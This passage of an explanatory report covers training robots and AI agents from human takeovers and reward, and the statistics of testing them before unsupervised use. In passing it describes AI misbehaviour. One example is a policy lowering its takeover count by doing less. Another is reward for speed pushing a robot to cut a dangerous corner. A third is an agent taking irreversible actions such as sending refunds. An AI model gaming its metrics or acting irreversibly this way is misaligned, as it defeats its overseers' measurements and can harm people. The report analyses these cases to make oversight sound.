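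The teacher can therefore take over after 29 wasted turns and still show the agent the way out, whereas a supervisor beside the stairwell has to step in in time. Such corrections mainly save computing time and teacher fees.

On a live system, the complaints agent can't unsend an email, and a customer may already have spent a mistaken refund. Sandbox training may not teach the agent to be careful with such actions. The tests in the software experiments check the finished code, so a run can still pass if the teacher deletes the wrong folder and then restores it, and the student would learn from both actions.

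These experiments measure solved tasks and costs, but not the damage agents cause. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* recommends sandboxes, restricted tools and human review before anyone adopts an agent's code, but it doesn't test whether its training makes harmful actions rarer. Better scores could even lead people to check agents' work less.

The most relevant evidence from live systems comes from Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. They recorded 400 runs in which 20 people worked with an agent on real websites and could take over at any time. People intervened to correct errors, break loops and enforce preferences they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some also stopped the agent before it made a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo.

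The researchers then trained models to predict these takeovers. The trained models were 61–63% more accurate than untrained ones, and users rated an agent that used a trained model 36.8% more useful. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions the takeovers prevented. Most of the tasks that people chose themselves were information searches, where a mistake does little damage.

A supervisor does have one advantage over the person watching the delivery robot, because the complaints agent can wait between turns. A program can hold every refund until somebody approves it, and a slow answer only causes a delay. Such a gate is easy to build for commands that always send, pay or delete something. It is harder to build for an agent that can write and run its own programs, because a script that looks harmless can also send, pay and delete things.

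## Going beyond the expert by adding trial and reward

Suppose the delivery robot's driver always hesitates for two seconds before entering the lift. A robot that copies the driver hesitates too, and more corrections won't help, because the driver also hesitates when correcting it. To become faster than its driver, the robot has to try something the driver didn't do and find out whether the meal arrives sooner.

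### Why a clone seldom beats its expert

Behaviour cloning scores a policy by how closely it matches the expert, so a policy that found a quicker way round a pram would score worse than an exact copy. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) state in *π\*0.6* that a policy trained by imitation can at best perform as well as its demonstrations. In practice, cloned policies tend to do worse than the expert. Cai and colleagues' simulated car fell slightly short of its expert, and the camera drone fell far short of its pilot.

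An imitator can sometimes outperform its expert. Suppose a driver picks the right action 98% of the time and otherwise slips at random, about 20 times in 1,000 decisions. A network trained with the log loss learns these probabilities. A robot that draws its actions from them slips about as often as the driver, but one that always takes the most probable action never slips. Training with squared error similarly removes the wobble of a shaky hand on the steering wheel, because errors to the left and right cancel out. The network still copies consistent errors, such as the drone pilot's habit of indicating turns that were too sharp.

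A clone can also combine the strengths of several experts. Suppose one driver always clips the doorframe, another always misjudges the lift, and a third always passes the pram too closely. Each makes one mistake per trip, but at each trouble spot the other two do the right thing. A robot that samples from the learned probabilities makes a mistake at each spot one time in three, so it averages one mistake per trip, like the drivers. A robot that always takes the most probable action makes no mistakes. But if two drivers made the same mistake, that mistake would become the most probable action.

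Both exceptions require the right action to be common in the recordings already. A clone of three slow drivers will be slow. The engineer could train only on the fastest tenth of the deliveries, which amounts to using delivery time as a reward. But that discards nine tenths of the data, and the robot still can't go faster than the drivers did at their fastest.

### Go, where a lost game costs nothing

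DeepMind first trained a network for its Go program, AlphaGo, on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from who won. The improved network beat the purely imitative one in more than 80% of games. In March 2016, the full program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

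AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same kind on human games, which predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse.

Trial and error was practical here because a computer can simulate Go exactly, the rules determine who has won, and every new game starts from an empty board. A single robot folding a shirt every three minutes would need 28 years of non-stop work to make 4.9 million attempts, and someone would have to crumple the shirt again before each one. Robot engineers therefore tend to have the robot learn from an expert first, then use trial and error to improve on the result.

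### Learning from demonstrations, takeovers and failures together

π\*0.6 is a vision-language-action model that the company Physical Intelligence released in November 2025. Its training method, RECAP, starts from a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. After further training on demonstrations of one task, the developers repeat these steps:

1. The robots attempt the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
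2. The new attempts join the demonstrations in a single dataset. Failed attempts stay in.
3. A *value function*, which is a second network, trains on this dataset to predict how long the task will still take.
4. The policy trains on the same dataset, with a label on each action for whether it went better than usual.

The reward is the same for every task:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

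where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. In a successful attempt, the rewards still to come therefore add up to minus the number of steps left. The value function $V$ estimates this sum from the camera images and the instruction.

To judge an action, a program compares the estimates before and after it. The *advantage* over the next $N$ steps is

$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

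Suppose the value function predicts that the delivery robot will need another 700 decisions, so $V = -700$. Twenty decisions later, it predicts another 660. The advantage is $-20 - 660 + 700 = +20$, because the robot made 40 decisions' worth of progress in 20. If the robot instead caught a wheel during those 20 decisions and the prediction rose to 720, the advantage would be $-40$.

The program adds "Advantage: positive" to the robot's written instruction if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. The policy learns by ordinary imitation which actions go with which label. When it works alone, its instruction always contains "Advantage: positive". Liufu and colleagues used a similar input to stop their towel-folding robot from copying its own mistakes, but they set the values with a fixed formula, whereas RECAP estimates them from experience,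 except that the operator's corrections always count as positive.

This can make the policy better than the behaviour in its dataset. Suppose that, in the recordings, the delivery robot pushes against a doorframe 80% of the time and backs up 20% of the time. Pushing turns out better than usual in 5% of cases and backing up in 90%. Among the actions with a positive label, the share of backing up is

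$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.05}\approx 82\%.$$

A policy that has learned this backs up 82% of the time when it always receives the positive label. In the next round, the robot backs up in most of the new recordings, and the process repeats. Amin and colleagues build on a proof that such a policy performs at least as well as the mixture of behaviours it learned from, provided the advantages are accurate.

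This works partly because the robot also learns from failed attempts. A recording of it pushing against a doorframe until time runs out teaches it to avoid doing that, whereas plain cloning would teach it to push. *Learning to Absorb Corrections* (2026), which trains robots to insert parts, divides the data differently. Its imitation policy learns only from successful actions, while the network that scores actions learns from both successes and failures.

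### What π\*0.6 gained from practice

Amin and colleagues tested the model on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. They measured success rates and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. The model had to make a double espresso within 200 seconds, without spilling anything or dropping the coffee holder. It had 600 seconds to fold a flat sheet into a box, label it and stack it.

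The finished model had more than twice the throughput and about half the failure rate of the same model after demonstrations alone, both on espresso and on button-up shirts, the hardest laundry item tested. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except those shirts. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for its packaging.

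The robots improved on T-shirts and shorts without any corrections. Four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and throughput rose by 50%. Success passed 90% after the first round, so the second mainly made the robots faster.

A stricter test targeted a single mistake. The researchers laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the robot often folded it with the collar facing down, and counted only shirts with the collar up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no takeovers or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. It learned to avoid the mistake from its own successful attempts, because training made the actions in those attempts more likely.

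The box task took more data, with 600 solo attempts and 360 attempts with expert takeovers in each round. Throughput fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from the reward. The baseline learned from demonstrations alone, while the finished model had a reward, corrections and hundreds of extra attempts. On T-shirts and shorts, two other reinforcement learning methods did far worse with the same data, so the way RECAP uses the reward matters. A policy trained on the takeovers alone would have been a more useful baseline.

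Amin and colleagues expect takeovers to be insufficient because taking control disrupts the robot's movement, even expert operators vary in quality, and a correction can't improve subtle things such as overall speed. They use takeovers mostly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. The second use is essential in the doorframe example, because if the robot never backs up in any recording, no label can make backing up more likely. Without a takeover, RECAP can discover backing up only through random variation in the policy's own actions.

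### Corrections as evidence about what works

HIL-SERL, a system from 2024, trains a small network for one task at a time, such as pushing a memory module into its slot. An operator first spends about five minutes recording images of finished and unfinished work, which are used to train a classifier to recognise success. The classifier gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. After 20 to 30 demonstrations, the robot starts practising, and the operator takes over when it gets stuck or runs into trouble.

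HIL-SERL learns a score $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the reward that will follow action $a$ in state $s$, and trains the policy to choose high-scoring actions. It uses the expert's corrections as further examples of actions and their results, rather than imitating them directly. Half of every training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, so they continue to influence training as the robot collects more of its own attempts.

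The method also makes robots faster because it discounts later rewards. Imitation provides no such incentive for speed. In the memory module task, which ran at ten steps a second, each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.97. A robot trained on corrections alone took 8.3 seconds, so the discounted reward for a success was $0.97^{83}$, or about 0.08. With HIL-SERL, the robot took 4.8 seconds, and the discounted reward was about 0.23.

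On the ten tasks that tested both methods, HIL-SERL reached 100% success, while HG-DAgger, in which the policy copies the supervisor's corrections, averaged 54%. Both methods had the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. The gap ranged from 5 points for clipping a cable into place to 98 points for fitting a timing belt. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6.

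The robot still needed the expert to learn from reward. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it never succeeded on any of three test tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of trials on the memory module, 0% on assembling a car dashboard, and 100% on flipping an object in a pan. A robot without help may never assemble a dashboard by chance, in which case it gets no reward to learn from.

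### When a rescue hides the danger

Combining takeovers with reward creates a problem that neither has alone. HIL-SERL advises against long takeovers that end in success, because they make the robot's scores too optimistic. Suppose the delivery robot turns towards the stairwell, the supervisor takes over, and the meal arrives six decisions late. The recording shows a successful delivery with a short delay, so the turn is judged no worse than a brush with the wall.

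A score trained on such runs estimates what happens when a supervisor is there to help. Recoverability, $u$, also assumes this help, so it is misleading for a robot that drives alone. RECAP's value function also learns from how whole attempts ended, so it could have the same problem.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in two ways. First, it treats up to ten of the robot's actions just before a takeover as worse than the actions a policy trained on successful human runs would have chosen, much as Spencer and colleagues blamed the last steps before a takeover. Second, it lets the operator mark a state as unrecoverable. Training then gives that state the value of a run that receives a penalty at every remaining step and never succeeds, and the low value spreads back to the actions that led there. However, the robot has to reach the unrecoverable state before the operator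 can mark it, which is acceptable when the failure is a jammed plug.

### Corrections as a limit on reinforcement learning

A robot that copies corrections too closely can't use reward to improve on them, but one that ignores them wastes attempts on hopeless actions. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) uses corrections to decide how far the robot may explore. It leaves a pretrained vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a small policy that adjusts the model's commands.

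Another network predicts how a person would correct each command and how much such corrections vary. It makes a separate prediction for each part of the command, such as the angle of each joint. If $\hat a_i$ is the predicted correction for part $i$, $\sigma_i$ is its typical variation and $D$ is the number of parts, then the adjusted command $a$ should satisfy

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{a_i-\hat a_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^{2}\le 0.3 .$$

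Zhao and colleagues used the limit of 0.3 for plugging in a phone charger. Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor slows to 0.8 metres a second near a pram, give or take 0.05, but steers anywhere within about 4 degrees of a typical angle. If the robot steers at exactly the predicted angle, its speed may differ from 0.8 by up to 0.04 metres a second. If it drives at exactly the predicted speed, its steering may differ from the predicted angle by up to 3.1 degrees. The limit therefore gives the robot more room to experiment where the supervisor's behaviour varies more.

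Real corrections vary in this way. On the charger task, their spread was about three times as large for the most variable joint as for the most consistent one. A version that copied the corrections directly was much worse at hanging up a packet of snacks.

Across three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE succeeded in 91.2% of trials on average, compared with 38.8% for the pretrained model. Two other methods reached 57.5% and 42.1%, but both also use reinforcement learning, so this is not a comparison of reward with imitation. The largest improvement was on the snack task, where the pretrained model never succeeded and BEE reached 85%.

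Luo and colleagues let the robot follow its estimates of reward, with no penalty for differing from the human, as long as its actions stay within the range of those people have taken in similar states. If its actions fall outside that range, training pulls them back. On a cable-routing task, the robot reached 90% success after about 70 minutes, compared with 45% when an imitation penalty was added within the range, based on one training run each. In one successful attempt late in training, the robot routed the cables in 57 steps, compared with 61 for the fastest of the 20 human demonstrations.

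The boundary doesn't always help. When assembling gears, the robot succeeded in 95% of trials with it and in all of them without it. Luo and colleagues suspect that the boundary restricts improvement on tasks that need only small adjustments, especially when people's corrections are inconsistent.

### Corrections alone against corrections with reward

Several groups have compared the two approaches on real robots under similar conditions, and they disagree about which works better.

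| Experiment | Tasks | Corrections alone | Corrections with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL's own tests | Ten assembly and handling tasks | 54% | 100% |
| Luo and colleagues | Five assembly and handling tasks | 42% | 5% (HIL-SERL); 96% (ReF-HIL) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Plugging in a phone charger | 63% | 100% (BEE) |
| *SOP* | Groceries, laundry and boxes | 94–98% | Lower (RECAP) |

The fairest comparison is probably by Luo and colleagues, who gave every method the same 20 demonstrations, starting positions and training schedule. HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks, for example by 87% to 17% at pushing a T-shaped block into place. ReF-HIL beat both. Adding a reward can therefore help a robot or make it much worse, depending on how the method uses the reward.

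HIL-SERL may have done poorly mostly because it had too little time to practice. ReF-HIL needed between 18 and 63 minutes of practice to reach 90% success on these tasks, whereas the tests in the HIL-SERL paper usually ran longer. A policy can copy a correction straight away, but learning a score for which actions lead to success takes many attempts. Zhao and colleagues also tried HIL-SERL on two tasks, and it never succeeded on either. It had at most 90 attempts and no pretrained robot model, while BEE started from a model trained on hundreds of demonstrations.

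On the charger task, Zhao and colleagues gave BEE and DAgger the same pretrained model and 90 attempts each. The pretrained model succeeded in 90% of trials, and DAgger's training on corrections lowered that to 63%. But this is one task with 60 trials per method, and DAgger doesn't normally make a good policy worse.

*SOP* (2026) reports the opposite result, although it comes from AgiBot, the same company as BEE. Ten two-armed robots shared one policy, sent their recordings to a central computer and received updated versions of the policy within seconds to tens of seconds. Training lasted three hours by default. HG-DAgger succeeded in 94%, 96% and 98% of trials on the three groups of tasks and did better than RECAP, the method behind π\*0.6. The gap was largest for restocking groceries, where training covered more than 500 objects. *SOP*'s explanation is that a value function has trouble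 learning accurate estimates for so many situations, whereas a correction directly shows the robot what to do in its current one.

Practice with corrections was also far more efficient than more demonstrations. In the same study, 80 extra hours of demonstrations raised a weaker model's success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%.

These results suggest starting with corrections, especially when the task is varied and the operators are good. A reward is worth adding when corrections stop helping, when operators correct inconsistently, or when the robot has to be faster or more precise than its operators. It is therefore worth adding for the delivery robot's pause at the lift, but not for its behaviour towards a child on the gallery, because the driver already handles that well and there is little to gain from experiments.

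### Failures that the robots could afford

All of these robots failed while learning. They misfolded shirts, missed slots and ran out of time, often hundreds of times. A person could shake out the shirt or put the part back, so the failures mainly took up an operator's time. Several methods even depend on failures, since a value function trained only on successes can't learn to recognize failure.

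The developers also limited the damage a failure could do. HIL-SERL's controller pulls the arm towards a target position like a spring, and it limits how far away that target can be. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of one centimetre, the spring presses with at most 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. This let the robot try wrong movements around a motherboard without breaking it. In the real-world tests of BEE, an operator watched and took over whenever the robot was about to fail in a way it couldn't recover from.

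The delivery robot could practise entering the lift this way if the doors reopen when they touch something, because a failed attempt would waste only a few seconds. Passing the stairwell is more dangerous, because a reward for fast deliveries encourages the robot to cut the corner, where it could fall. Suppose cutting the corner saves two decisions per delivery and causes a fall once in 10,000 deliveries. If the penalty for a fall is 1,000 decisions, the expected penalty is only 0.1 decisions per delivery, so cutting the corner still earns more reward on average. The penalty for a fall would have to exceed 20,000 decisions to change that.

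Even a correct penalty may have no effect, because the robot may never fall during practice. In a round of 300 deliveries, the same number as the laundry robots' attempts, there is a 97% chance of no falls. The value function then learns only that the shortcut is faster. A limit like BEE's would pull the robot back towards the driver's line, but Zhao and colleagues' policy kept breaking its limit in some states throughout training. The engineer would do better to fix the robot's line and speed past the stairs in advance, and let reward shape only the parts of the route where a failure does little harm.

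## Testing whether the policy can be left alone

The delivery robot has always had a supervisor nearby on the gallery. Before running the robot unsupervised, the engineer needs to know how often it would fail. The takeover rate is the easiest evidence to get, because training with takeovers already produces it.

### What a falling takeover rate means

The simplest intervention rate is the share of runs with a takeover. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) instead uses the share of decisions during which a person or a system is intervening, and notes that the result depends heavily on the threshold for intervening.

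The falling rate that Su and colleagues use to decide when to stop collecting corrections is a poor measure of how often a robot would fail alone, because it also depends on the supervisor. Let $f$ be the probability that a delivery would fail without help, $h$ the share of those failures that the supervisor steps in to prevent, and $a$ the probability of a takeover in a delivery that would have gone well anyway. Then

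$$\text{takeover rate} = fh + (1-f)\,a .$$

Suppose the supervisor catches every failure, so $h = 1$:

| Failure rate without help | Unneeded takeovers | Takeover rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5.95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% |

Making the robot ten times as reliable lowers the takeover rate by less than one percentage point. If the supervisor relaxes instead, the rate falls by two thirds even though the robot has not improved.

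Real supervisors do differ in this way. Zou and colleagues had six first-time users and some experienced users correct the same policy on the bread-inserting task. The experienced users intervened less often, apparently because they could anticipate failures. Many takeovers also may not help. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when it stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections, as judged by a reference score for each task.

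A policy can lower its intervention rate by doing less, as a delivery robot would if it never left the shop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) starts from the premise that avoiding interventions does not by itself define good behaviour.

Regulators of self-driving cars have relied on a similar measure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies to report disengagements, in which a test car's automated driving ends and a person takes over. It then proposed to replace these reports with more precise measures of safety. The rules it adopted in April 2026 focus on system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

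### Keeping some runs free of help

When an expert takes over, we can't see what the policy would have done next. In a simulator, the engineer can restore the moment of the takeover and let the policy continue, but on a real robot the engineer has to estimate the outcome. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict how much progress an exploring robot would make with and without help. Each recorded moment shows only one of the two outcomes, so the network has to infer the other from similar moments.

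The more direct solution is to run the policy without help. In each round of *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the policy first makes 50 attempts without intervention, which measure its success. An operator then supervises a separate 50 or 100 attempts and corrects mistakes. The unassisted attempts start from new object positions. The policy doesn't change within a round, so all the results from that round describe the same policy.

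The robots completed 98% of the supervised attempts with the operator's help, so that figure measures their combined performance. In one example, a policy working alone succeeded in 86% of attempts, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. It failed about 53% of the time from those positions and about 1% of the time from the others. An engineer who tested it only from the easier positions would have measured about 99% success.

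Unassisted runs also help to interpret a fall in the takeover rate. If unassisted success rises over the same period, the policy is probably improving, but if it stays the same, the supervisor has probably become less cautious.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the robot completes $n$ unassisted runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

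$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 20 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9%. Even if the robot failed one delivery in eight on average, 20 clean runs would not be very surprising.

Showing that a policy fails in fewer than one run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 500 hours at ten minutes per run, including loading. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs. The policy has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. A policy that fails on average once in 3,000 runs has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

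Testing for catastrophes quickly becomes impractical. To show that the robot falls down the stairs less than once in ten years, one robot would have to work for 30 years without a fall. Twenty robots could do it in 18 months, but only if nobody changed the policy during that time, because runs from before an update aren't tests of the new policy.

The rule also requires the runs to be independent and to come from the same conditions. Testers break this requirement if, for example, they carry on until they have seen enough successes, or test at sunset as the light changes (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024, *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*). They should therefore fix the number of runs and the starting conditions in advance. Gao and colleagues point out that an episode of 1,000 steps still counts as only one trial.

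### What published tests can show

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 that tested a real robot, 19 did not report how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that gave a number per task or condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. The counts have hardly grown since 2024. They are only slightly better in robot research more broadly, where most studies report about 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025).

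The table gives the highest failure rate that a perfect score would leave plausible.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit | Who uses this number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Most common count in Abuelsamen's survey |
| 15 | 18.1% | Median count in the same survey |
| 20 | 13.9% | Su and colleagues, for each garment |
| 50 | 5.8% | Ankile and colleagues, for each round |
| 100 | 3.0% | Abuelsamen's proposed standard |
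| 3,000 | 0.1% | Needed to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 |

Su and colleagues' robot folded skirts and towels successfully in all 20 trials of each. These are good results, but a robot that fails on one towel in eight would still have about a 7% chance of folding 20 towels in a row.

Small tests are more useful for comparing policies, but even a comparison takes more runs than most papers report. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs per policy. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reduces the work by up to 70% with a statistical test that lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Testers can also tell policies apart in fewer runs if they score how much of the task each run completed.

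Graded scores can reveal danger before the first accident. For example, the engineer could record how close the robot comes to the stairs on every delivery. Vincent and colleagues' method puts a limit on the whole distribution of such scores. With 50 runs, a standard version of that limit is 17 percentage points above the observed share of runs that come within any given distance of the stairs. That is precise enough to detect a robot that often cuts the corner, but far too coarse to rule out one fall in 1,000 deliveries.

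*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting the test conditions and describing the failures in words as well as counting them. A success rate alone doesn't show whether a robot failed by serving cold soup or by falling down the stairs.

### When the conditions change

A limit on a policy's success or failure rate applies only to conditions like those of the test. Vincent and colleagues trained a robot to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, which gives a 95% lower limit of 64% on its success rate. With another red object in view, it succeeded in only 4 of 50 runs.

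People are bad at guessing which changes will affect a policy. In the same group's simulations, changing the colour of a can and the floor greatly reduced the policy's performance, while changing the colour of a cube made little difference. Gao and colleagues describe a policy whose success rate fell from 95.3% to 16.8% when the camera moved.

Rare conditions cause the same problem inside a single building. If somebody leaves the stairwell gate open during one delivery in 1,000, a test of 3,000 deliveries will include about three with an open gate. Three clean passes rule out only a failure rate above 63% when the gate is open. In a building where the gate is open half the time, the robot could fail in nearly a third of its deliveries, despite its 3,000 clean runs.

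### A long run without a break

A long demonstration doesn't by itself establish a failure rate, though it looks more convincing than a list of trials. Amin and colleagues' espresso robot ran for 13 hours, which shows that the hardware lasted and that the robot could keep starting new drinks, but the robot can spoil a drink and carry on. Even if it had made a perfect drink every 200 seconds, its 234 drinks would only put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1.3%. Those drinks would also all come from one machine in one place, so they would be weaker evidence than 234 independent trials.

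Gao and colleagues say such runs need records of failures, maintenance and human support. Refilling the beans is ordinary work, but straightening a cup before the robot reaches for it may prevent a failure.

### The robot has to be able to fail

The engineer has to let the robot drive past the stairs without a gate to find out whether it falls down them. A gate would prevent a fall, but the test would no longer show what the robot does without one.

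A test can still be valid with a supervisor present. If the supervisor watches 3,000 deliveries and never touches the controls, the robot has completed 3,000 runs unassisted. If the supervisor takes over during a run, though, nobody knows how that run would have ended. The engineer can be cautious and count every takeover as a failure. With six takeovers in 3,000 deliveries, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 1 in 250. But a supervisor who steps in needlessly in 5% of deliveries pushes that limit above 5%, however good the robot is. Waiting longer before each takeover would improve the measurement but make an accident more likely.

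Sometimes the engineer can make the failure harmless without changing what the robot sees. A slack tether behind the robot would let it roll over the edge without falling down the stairs. A dummy can stand in for a child, although a dummy won't suddenly run back for a dropped toy.

### Looking for failures in simulation

A simulated robot can fall as often as necessary, so the engineer can search for the conditions that make it fall. Gao and colleagues describe programs that vary the disturbances until they find a failure, or the most likely failure. To estimate how common a rare failure is, the engineer can simulate the dangerous condition more often than it really occurs, then correct for the difference. Suppose the gate is open in half of 10,000 simulated deliveries and the robot falls in 50 of those 5,000. If gates are really open once in 1,000 deliveries, the estimated risk from open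 gates is $0.001 \times 0.01$, or one fall in 100,000 deliveries.

This estimate is reliable only if the simulator is accurate. In one comparison that Gao and colleagues cite, success in simulation had a correlation of 0.92 with real success across six versions of robot policies, compared with 0.31 for errors on recorded actions. But Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 on the real arm. A simulator that overestimated success by that much would be dangerous.

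*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* corrects for such errors by combining many simulated trials with a few real ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{simulated success rate} + \text{average of (real result} - \text{simulated result)},$$

where the average comes from trials with matching starting conditions. If the simulator gives 96% and the real robot does 5 points worse in the matched trials, the estimate is 91%. According to Abuelsamen, the method saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the simulator predicts them well, and none when it doesn't. That helps with ordinary success rates, but 3,000 real runs would still become more than 2,000.

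### Releasing the robot in stages

The engineer can also let the robot work alone where failures do little harm, then allow it into more places as it completes more runs without problems. California takes this approach to self-driving vehicles. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* explains that manufacturers must test with a safety driver before they test without one. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* puts the distance for each phase at 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

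If a car completes 50,000 miles without a serious crash, its true rate could still be as high as about one serious crash per 17,000 miles. That is a weak guarantee, so the decision can't be based on mileage alone. Manufacturers must also submit a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe, and the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed and weather conditions. The rules are too new for anyone to know how many crashes the stages prevent.

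Stages limit the number of failures more reliably than their severity. After $n$ clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is $3/n$, so the next $n$ runs could still contain three failures on average. If each stage is as long as all the earlier ones together, that number stays at three. Moving to the next stage is acceptable if it risks three cold meals, but not if it risks three falls down the stairs. Clean runs in the hall can therefore justify moving the delivery robot to a gated gallery, but letting it pass an open stairwell alone requires stronger evidence than a clean record in easier places.

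### Keeping the supervisor

The remaining option is to keep the supervisor, which continues to take up working hours. Besides preventing accidents, this makes low risks easier to demonstrate. Suppose the robot completes 3,000 deliveries without a failure or a takeover, so its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The engineer also stages 30 dangerous swerves without warning, and the supervisor stops all of them in time, so the supervisor's miss rate is probably below 10%. Together, these limits suggest less than one accident in 10,000 deliveries. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 deliveries without an accident.

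The multiplication works only if the supervisor is as likely to catch a real failure as a staged one. A sudden swerve is easier to notice than a smooth roll towards an open gate.
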